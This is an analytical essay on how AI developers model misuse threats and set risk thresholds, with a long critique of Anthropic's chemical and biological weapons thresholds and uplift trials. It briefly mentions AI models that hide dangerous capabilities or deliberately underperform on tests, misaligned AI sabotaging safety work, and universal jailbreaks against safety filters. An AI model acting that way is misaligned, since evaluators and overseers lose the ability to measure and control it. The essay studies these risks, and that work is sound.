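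A company can argue that it is responsible only for the difference its own model makes. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accept this reasoning up to a point. They found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. To make this comparison properly, a company would need to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, but rivals do not publish everything about either.

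The total risk could rise even if the company knew both. Some risks grow with the number of users, and an attacker may do more with two models than with either alone. Williams and colleagues also describe how one company that weakens its safeguards could lead many others to do the same. They add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

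These baselines suit different decisions. To decide how much its own safeguards can achieve, a company needs to know what attackers can get elsewhere. A government deciding whether hospitals need better protection needs to know the total uplift, including from every model already released. A developer that reports only how much uplift its model adds over rival models leaves out that total.

Comparison with a no-AI baseline works less well for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that no equivalent baseline exists in this case, because the model itself would be doing the harm.

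### Trials with novices

An uplift study gives some people a model and others only the baseline resources, then compares their results. In biology, the hardest part to test is physical laboratory (wet lab) work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which people without laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure. Some used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others used only the internet. The pilot was too small to produce statistically significant results.

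*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial, run from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teachers, and could retry each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

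The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's ran from about 0.25 to 2.6.

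The model group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, they designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a lower chance of success.

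Unlike in the hospital example, that estimate should not be multiplied across tasks. Three successive 1.4-fold improvements would almost triple overall success, but the same statistical model estimated only a 1.32-fold increase for the three core tasks together. The tasks were also not independent, because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt to produce the virus.

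Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it covers only part of the pathway to a weapon. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, so a determined attacker might use the models better. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

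The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers of the tested models. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main measure in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

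*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

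The study had just 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and everyone knew whether they had a model. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants were not getting the best available help. A more experienced user, or a novice who let the model do the work, might therefore gain more.

The gap between the two studies may reflect bad advice from the models as well as novices' lack of practical skill. Participants in the wet-lab trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which is consistent with a lack of practical skill. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Newer models may remove that second bottleneck.

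Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the trial's transcripts and notebooks to separate the two. In the task they examined, participants had to choose genetic material and a method at a computer before doing any laboratory work. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. A lack of practical skill therefore seemed to have stopped most of them.

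But the notebooks showed that many participants had requested the correct materials along with incorrect ones, then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a chance of succeeding at the practical stage. Twelve succeeded, which is 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56.

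If all 60 participants had chosen the right materials and method, and had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did choose correctly, about 25 would have completed the task. That is probably too optimistic, because those 29 may also have been better in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the practical stage anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a larger effect is plausible in a new trial. But 17 of the 29 still failed at the bench, and a test of written advice cannot measure how many of them a better model would have helped.

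## From harm to capability threshold

Once a developer has worked out who might misuse a model and how, it still has to decide which harms are bad enough to plan for and how capable a model must be before the developer adds safeguards.

### Describing the harm

An attack on a hospital could kill or injure patients, cost the hospital money or stop it treating anyone for a month. Frameworks that give figures mostly count deaths, serious injuries and financial losses. Other harms are harder to count. The US emergency agency FEMA includes disruption and damage to "national morale" in its definition of a catastrophic incident, but gives no numbers. The UK's National Risk Register defines an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Frontier Model Forum, which cites both definitions, says developers have no standard figure of their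 own. Where company frameworks and legal texts set a minimum number of deaths, it ranges from about 50 to thousands.

Speed matters because it determines whether anyone can step in. A thousand deaths in one night would leave no time to respond, while the same number over ten years would give doctors, police and the developer many chances to notice. Reversibility matters for a similar reason, since a hospital can restore locked records from a backup but nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading.

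It can also matter whether the harm comes from a single incident. Suppose the man with the grudge locks the records of forty hospitals and two patients die at each, for a total of 80 deaths. The campaign would meet a minimum of 50 deaths per incident if it counted as one incident, but not if each attack counted separately. This question is more pressing with AI models because they can help an attacker repeat a small attack many times.

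In its June 2025 report, the Forum gives four features of the risks that belong in a frontier AI framework. The model makes the harm more likely than existing tools do, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible pathway to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible. A pathway can be credible even if the harm is unlikely, so low probability alone doesn't exclude a risk. The Forum includes the last feature because developers may have no time to react to a sudden harm, so they have to prevent it. Irreversible harms can qualify even if they build up slowly, but harms that are both slow and reversible don't, even if they eventually affect more people.

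### What a minimum harm leaves out

Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that kills 40 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of one that kills 10,000. On average, the smaller attack would kill 4 people a year and the larger would kill 1. A developer whose framework covers only harms of more than 50 deaths would plan for the larger attack and ignore the smaller one, even though the smaller one is expected to kill more people. Over a century, we would expect about ten of the smaller attacks and 400 deaths from them, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the larger attack would never happen.

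The answer can change if 40 deaths is only an average. For example, if four in five of the smaller attacks killed 35 people and the rest killed 60, the average would still be 40, but there would be a 1-in-50 chance each year of an attack above the minimum. That would add 1.2 expected deaths a year, slightly more than the 10,000-death attack. An analyst who records only the typical outcome would miss these larger attacks.

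There are still good reasons to set a minimum level of harm. After an attack that kills 40 people, a government can investigate and a developer can change its product before the next one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that irreversible or very large harms offer few such chances to learn. Very large attacks may also do disproportionate damage, because a city's hospitals could treat 40 poisoned people but not 10,000. Without a minimum, a developer would have to hold back a model over any possible harm, and so would never release one.

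The Forum describes frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny and says many developers have broader policies for other risks, so whether a minimum is reasonable depends on those policies. If none of those policies covers the 40-death attack, the developer has left out the larger expected harm.

### Four kinds of threshold

A developer aims to act before the harm happens, so it can't use a minimum harm to decide when to act. It needs a threshold it can check a model against. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold, shown here with invented examples.

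| Kind of threshold | What the developer measures | Example for attacks on hospitals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Processing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Poor guide to what the model can do |
| Capability | What the model can do | It can write software that locks a hospital's records before staff notice | Leaves out how many people would use the ability, and against what defences |
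| Outcome | Whether the model would let an attacker complete a described scenario | A novice could use it to lock the records of ten hospitals | Realistic scenarios are hard to write and test |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of the harm | More than a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of 50 deaths | Estimates are unreliable |

Compute is the easiest type of threshold to measure. However, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* explains that developers can reach the same ability with less compute if they use better data or more efficient methods. Increasingly capable models will therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using compute only as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look.

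A risk threshold is the most direct of the four, but it requires estimating the probability of events that have rarely or never happened. The Forum says capability thresholds have become the most common kind in biosafety because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than compute.

In practice, capability and outcome thresholds often overlap. The usual biosafety threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. This threshold describes an actor and a harm as well as a capability. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so two developers could adopt the same threshold and disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

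Developers typically first assess whether a model crosses what the Forum calls an "enabling capability threshold", meaning that it could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. They then add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it, so a model that crosses the threshold can still be released.

### The argument for a threshold

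Suppose a developer chooses the capability threshold in the table, the ability to write software that locks a hospital's records before staff notice. In the earlier four-step example, this was the step at which attackers were most likely to fail. The argument for the threshold has four premises:

1. Attackers need this ability to cause the harm, and most of them lack it.
2. Tests can detect when a model has it.
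3. A model that has it raises the risk materially.
4. The safeguards tied to the threshold reduce that risk.

If all four premises are true, the developer should add the safeguards once tests show that a model has the ability. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

**Attackers may find a way to do without the ability.** The man could copy the hospital's records and threaten to publish them instead of locking them. Murray and colleagues report that the Cl0p ransomware group, once known for both locking and stealing its victims' data, now increasingly just steals it.

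The developer can reply by choosing an ability that every known pathway requires, such as getting into the hospital's network. Such an ability is easier to find in biology, where someone must physically produce the weapon, than in cybersecurity, where attackers often change their methods. This approach doesn't help with pathways that nobody has thought of.

**Tests can detect the capability.** A model that has the capability might still fail a test because it refuses to answer, or because the testers lack tools that attackers will later build. Stelling and colleagues add that an advanced model might conceal a dangerous capability. Tests can also overstate a capability, as when a model answers written biology questions well but novices who use it still fail in the laboratory.

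Developers can deal with some of these problems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, the leading companies test versions of their models that have extra tools and don't refuse requests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence because a single test rarely settles whether a model has reached a threshold. A developer can also leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold, although this means restricting some models unnecessarily. The margin gives little protection if a model deliberately does badly on tests.

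**The ability raises the risk.** Murray and colleagues attack this premise most directly. Tests measure what a model can do, but the risk also depends on how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how well those targets defend themselves. In the hospital example, the model raised the expected number of successful attacks from one a year to three. Now suppose hospitals keep backups that are hard to reach, so that an attacker's chance of preventing a hospital from restoring its records falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The same model then raises the expected number from 0.1 a year to 0.3. Its test results would be the same and it would still triple the number of attacks, but it would add only one every five years instead of two every year.

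The usual reply is that a threshold is only a trigger. The Forum says developers should use the biosafety threshold mainly to decide whether to do further risk assessments or add safeguards. This use requires much less evidence, since the developer only has to show that the ability might matter. But that evidence doesn't show which safeguards the developer needs or how strong they should be.

Murray and colleagues argue that developers who don't measure the risk can't know how much their safeguards reduce it or show that the reduction is enough. Developers can still test the safeguards directly. The public test of Anthropic's filters, for example, showed that they make misuse harder, but it didn't show how many attacks they prevent.

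The argument also needs a rule for what happens if the safeguards are inadequate. Stelling and colleagues say the developer should commit to pausing development or deployment until they are good enough. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Without such a pledge, a threshold can still prompt a developer to add safeguards, but the developer remains free to release the model even if those safeguards are inadequate.

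### Putting numbers on the risk

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the risk itself in nine cyber risk models published in December 2025. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, led the work, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the general method. The models build on the kind of calculation in the hospital example, mainly by linking test results to risk. Experts estimate how each number in the calculation would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem.

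The problems came from Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking ability. For a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten factors, such as the number of attackers or the chance of getting into a network, at five levels of difficulty. Each of the resulting 50 sets of estimates included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers at a workshop and estimated again.

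This takes weeks or months for one scenario, so for the others the researchers used five simulated experts, which were personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the small-business scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower.

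Such differences compound because the risk model multiplies the factors. If one group's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage per attack were all 70 per cent lower than the other's, its estimate of the total loss would be about 1/37 of the other's. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. If a regulator set a limit between the two estimates, whether an AI model passed would depend on which experts were used.

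Amateur phishing showed the largest proportional increase in risk from the AI systems of late 2025. In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, leaving out some of the rare, very costly attacks that raise the average, which may explain part of the apparent reduction.

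The baseline is uncertain too, because attackers rarely publicise their failures, victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and data on success rates at each step are scarce. The risk models also link risk to specific test problems, which limits the range of capability they can cover. Murray and colleagues estimated that risk would rise significantly again if AI could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks they used. Beyond that point, two systems would get the same estimate even if one were far more capable.

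*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, still describes risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent and the limits of expert estimates as underexplored. The existing numerical estimates are too uncertain to serve as risk thresholds, but they give critics something more specific to correct than a developer's description of a risk as "significant".

### How outsiders grade the companies

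Stelling and colleagues, most of them also at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification, which includes threat modelling, was 16 per cent. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 47 per cent. For risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the two figures were 17 and 39 per cent.

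Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. All scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, because they often relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. These results support two of the objections to capability thresholds: that attackers may use pathways nobody has considered, and that developers don't say how much risk is too much.

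The percentages call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues looked for written commitments and did not grade their quality or check whether companies kept them. They also suggest that some methods of risk analysis may not yet exist for frontier AI, which would help explain why even the imaginary company scored only 39 per cent. SaferAI advocates numerical risk models, so frameworks without them predictably did badly on its criteria.

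The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. A panel of experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published their own frameworks and received a D- or an F. Each grade combines risk identification with analysis, safeguards and governance, so the index has no separate grade for threat modelling.

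The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and praised Meta's threat modelling, though they found Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. The index's evidence sheets show that xAI describes threat modelling only for biological and chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute also found that thresholds were rarely quantitative, so outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

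The two assessments agree on much, but they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades. A low grade from the institute for threat modelling could reflect either poor work or limited disclosure, because the institute relies on public information, which it says makes the two hard to distinguish.

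### How much to publish

Developers disclose little about their threat modelling. In a 2025 evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute noted that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave no specific methods for threat modelling, no list of risk scenarios and no complete risk models. By June 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to discuss threat models in separate risk reports every three to six months. In its 2026 index, the institute still found no specific threat-modelling methods in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

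One reason to withhold detail is that a good threat model could help an attacker. For a biological weapon, it would identify the steps where most people fail and the help they would need to succeed. Publishing the exact test questions might be dangerous for the same reason. A developer could also train a model to pass published questions without changing what the model can do.

Developers also want room to adapt. The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks have to change as understanding of the risks improves, and a detailed commitment could soon tie a company to the wrong test or an outdated safeguard. SB 53 may strengthen this reason to be vague, because a company can break the law by departing from its published framework, and a departure is easier to show when the framework is specific.

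Neither reason justifies withholding everything. An attacker learns almost nothing from the minimum harm a company uses, the type of actor it considers, or the probability at which it would refuse to release a model. Companies can also describe dangerous steps in general terms, as xAI does for biological and chemical weapons, and show the details to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

A company can publish a specific threshold and adapt it later, provided that it explains the change. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but they object that some companies have weakened commitments without clear justification. They argue that if outsiders see no record of the changes and the reasons for them, they cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

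## Anthropic: help given to a named kind of actor

Each of Anthropic's misuse thresholds describes a kind of person or team and the help a model would have to give them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, contains two, both for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 novel ones.

### The two weapons thresholds

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
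|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Misuse mechanism | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | The model can "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist, from designing the agent to spreading it |
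| Minimum harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Potential for "catastrophic harm", in particular on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The actor in CB-1 is the novice found in most AI threat models. Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly" or "catastrophic", but a footnote gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk. Taken literally, those examples would exclude a nerve-agent attack that killed 500 people. Anthropic is less strict in practice. Its filters also block high-priority chemical weapons content, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document released with that model.

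The CB-2 team has money and capable scientists but lacks a rare kind of expert. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of these experts in the world. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of such an expert for the whole job of designing, testing, preparing and releasing the weapon. CB-2 is mainly a threshold for biological weapons, because a chemical weapon doesn't spread from person to person and so could hardly match the millions of deaths from COVID-19. Anthropic doesn't define "novel", so it is unclear whether a known virus with a few altered genes would count.

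Some dangerous teams fit neither description. Suppose a model helps a group of experienced virologists produce a known pathogen in half the time. They have far more than a basic technical background, and their weapon isn't novel. Filters built for CB-1 would still hinder them, because a filter responds to what someone asks, not to their qualifications. But a model that helped only such experts would cross neither threshold.

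For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters, vetting for customers who use unfiltered models, and security for the model weights. For CB-2, it would extend protections of at least that strength to more uses and tell policymakers which pathways worry it most. For the whole industry, it recommends stronger safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, with security roughly at RAND's level 4, which corresponds to operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Anthropic says it can't commit to those recommendations unilaterally. So although it names a stronger actor in CB-2 than in CB-1, it hasn't promised safeguards strong enough to stop that actor.

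### From the 2023 baseline to the 2026 rewrite

The October 2024 version of the policy used the online resources available in 2023 as its baseline. Anthropic has since kept the year but described the baseline differently. In its ASL-3 safeguards report of May 2025, it compared its models with the tools attackers would have had in 2023. CB-2 now refers to the best AI models of 2023. That baseline is slightly higher than search engines and textbooks, since GPT-4 was already available that year, but the difference is small compared with the progress since then.

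At first the policy's weapons threshold covered only people with basic technical training. In March 2025 Anthropic added a second threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. Both thresholds then covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The safeguards report shows how the novice threat model determined what Anthropic built. Anthropic's analysts, who consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, expected a novice to need sustained help, so a trick that got one answer past the filters would be of little use. The novice would need what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field and still produces detailed, correct answers. Anthropic therefore tried to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix, rather than trying to stop every harmful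 answer.

Anthropic offered up to $26,000 to anyone who reported a jailbreak. If a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a good one, the maximum reward comes to $520 an hour. Anthropic also hired firms to look for jailbreaks for sale on black markets. In the public test of its earlier filters, even people who had extracted seven of the eight answers needed at least three more hours to get the last. On seven of the eight questions, the answers that got through contained less detail than an unfiltered model's, probably in large part because testers moved on once an answer was good enough to pass. The filters Anthropic deployed were smaller than the ones in the test, so they may have been easier to defeat.

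If the threat model is wrong, these safeguards could fail in ways the tests would not reveal. Anthropic acknowledged that it had less protection against threats that need only a little guidance, or that pursue a weapon by a method it had not studied. It considered both less likely but was unsure of this.

The same threat model led Anthropic to relax a security requirement. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that the novice threat depends on large numbers of people getting an unfiltered model, which was more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees could steal the weights. However, a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unfiltered model, so the number of potential thieves is a poor guide to the risk.

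Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) changed both the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them. It replaced the state programme in one threshold with "threat actors", giving "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example, and that threshold now required harm "far beyond" that of COVID-19. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from both thresholds and added the condition about catastrophic damages to the novice threshold.

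According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to all developers. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite from inside the company, anticipates that some readers will regret the loss of firm commitments, but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy.

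### The change of May 2026

Anthropic used that freedom again three months later in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026 with a new CB-2 threshold. The Opus 4.8 system card, published two days later, prints the old and new texts side by side.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team" | Unclear: more money, perhaps less expertise |
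| Misuse mechanism | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts, "end-to-end" | Harder to cross |
| Minimum harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Easier to cross |

Secondary accounts describe a move from helping expert-backed teams to substituting for world-leading specialists. They describe the mechanism correctly but omit that the minimum harm is also lower.

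Anthropic says the new text is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". A reasonable argument for the change is that "significantly help" has no agreed meaning, and a model that saved a team a few months of reading might satisfy it. The new wording identifies a bottleneck, the scarcity of expertise. If only a few hundred people could design such a weapon, and almost none of them would, the risk rises sharply when anyone with enough money can get the same expertise from a model. Assessors can also compare a model with a specialist more easily than they can decide how much help is significant.

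*Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical review of the system card posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes the threat model. The reviewer argues that many barriers together prevent novel weapons, that a well-funded state might succeed with second-rate virologists, and that the whole job might not have to depend on one model. The reviewer calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross and says the change weakens the policy, but can see why someone might favour the new position.

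"Strictly harder" is an overstatement, because a model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon as deadly as COVID-19, but no deadlier, would cross the new threshold and not the old one. The lower minimum harm probably matters less than the stricter mechanism, though, because nobody can predict the death toll of an unreleased pathogen precisely enough to separate "comparable to" from "far beyond".

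Anthropic's description of the change is harder to defend. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold, but in the system card it calls the change a clarification. Its reason is that its past arguments for why models hadn't crossed the old threshold would also show that they hadn't crossed the new one. But the same would be true if the new threshold were simply harder to cross. To show that the two are equivalent, Anthropic would also have to argue that any model crossing the old threshold would cross the new one.

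A model could meet the February wording but not the May wording. Suppose a well-funded team already employs a leading virologist, and a model cuts the time they need to design a deadly new virus from six years to two. The model would count under the February wording because it has significantly helped an expert-backed team. It may not count under the May wording, because it hasn't replaced anyone the team would otherwise have had to recruit.

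Anthropic is least certain about this kind of team. In the same system card, it judged that Opus 4.8 offered limited uplift to people who couldn't already develop such weapons, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise. The new wording largely removes the need to decide whether that acceleration is significant, which the old wording would have required.

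There is little sign that the change let Opus 4.8 avoid a threshold it would otherwise have crossed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another critical reading, points out that failing to reach the new threshold doesn't show whether a model reaches the old one. But Anthropic had already judged, under the old wording, that its more capable Claude Mythos Preview didn't cross CB-2, so if Opus 4.8 is weaker, it shouldn't cross the old threshold either. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests, but Anthropic says neither result indicates a material increase in uplift and attributes one of them mainly to a grading script that wrongly marked Mythos Preview down. This reasoning can't settle the question for models more capable than Mythos Preview.

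The broader objection is that developers move thresholds as their models approach them. The timing fits but doesn't establish the motive. Anthropic changed the wording as it became less sure what its models could do for experts, and by September it could no longer say that they were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user. But a company might also revise its threshold at that point because it was learning more about the threat. Anthropic published both texts, and its rules require the board to approve any change, but its one-line reason gives outsiders little basis for telling the two explanations apart. Anthropic could answer the objection by assessing its next few models under both wordings and publishing both results.

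The result matters because crossing CB-2 commits Anthropic to widening its protections beyond the existing filters. Those filters let through most of the venom and toxin research described in its September 2026 report.

### How Anthropic applies the thresholds

Anthropic applies CB-1 protections to its new frontier models by default, so it no longer has to determine whether each one crosses the CB-1 threshold. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on a test of practical virology questions, on which experts averaged 0.22. It exceeded Anthropic's mark for notable ability on one of two long virology tasks and narrowly missed it on the other. Such scores don't establish that a beginner could make anything, as the laboratory trials with novices showed. Anthropic concluded that the model might save even experts substantial time, and that with its safeguards in place the remaining catastrophic risk was "very low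 but not negligible".

Anthropic has to decide whether CB-2 applies to a model. For Opus 4.8, it used two automated tests developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model received a small set of measurements of how well certain RNA sequences worked, and had to predict how well others would work and then design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Opus 4.8's predictions beat the 90th percentile of those people on average, but its designs fell short of the 75th. In the other test, the model had to predict which changes to the shell of a virus used in gene therapy would still let the shell form properly. It did better than a standard specialised program.

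Anthropic calls both tests early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". They cover part of the design work and leave out preparing and releasing a weapon. They also measure the model working alone, whereas CB-2 depends on what a team could do with it. Anthropic's decision therefore relied more on its earlier assessment of Mythos Preview, a model it had found weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. Because it considered Opus 4.8 no more capable than Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran no new expert red-teaming or uplift trials.

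This saves effort, but an error in the assessment of the first model carries over to every model that Anthropic compares with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also begins its risk assessment by comparing the model with another, Claude Fable 5.

For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did use human experts as well as automated tests, and again concluded that the model didn't cross CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that a crossing is unlikely but finds the evidence for this weak. Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on experts' judgements that the model lacked strategic sense and expert-level ideas. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that the RNA test understated the model's ability, because they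 estimate that the people who took it had two to ten times the model's resources.

Their main complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of these findings, although it gave outside groups a near-final version of the model to test for other risks. The CB-2 wording makes such a check more important because no automated test can show that a model replaces a world-leading specialist, so the decision rests on the opinions of a few people whom Anthropic chose.

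System cards cover one model at a time, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to assess the company's models together. For each threat model, the policy requires Anthropic to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and to discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. The estimate must be absolute, so Anthropic can't leave out a risk because competitors' models pose it too. It may still justify going ahead on those grounds, but it must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If this justification plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

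Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period from the February report to 15 July, which includes the change to CB-2. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were released after the period covered, so readers have to rely on the system cards for those models. The policy requires outside review if a report covers models that cross the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. It also requires a review, which may be public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic can commission a review in other cases too. SecureBio has assessed a recent Risk Report.

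### Cyber offence and the Frontier Compliance Framework

The policy has two further thresholds, neither of which starts from a human attacker. One concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which might sabotage safety work and make a later catastrophe much more likely. The other concerns automated research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The safeguards that Anthropic recommends at that point do address human threat actors, including users backed by the most capable states and insiders as senior as the chief executive.

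None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and reports the results in a separate part of each system card, but the policy sets no level at which those results would require action. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 without safeguards produced a fully working exploit for 8.8 per cent of targets, compared with 1.2 per cent for its predecessor. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's score on one cyber test fell from 78.8 to 1.0 per cent. According to *Construct validity*, Anthropic measured this without anyone trying to defeat the safeguards, so the lower figure may not hold against a determined attacker.

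*Claude Opus 4.8* describes the decision to leave cyber risk out of the policy as "more than a little nuts", even if it works in practice. It also says Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of the model's cyber abilities. If so, the company restricted its most capable model over a risk for which its main safety policy has no threshold.

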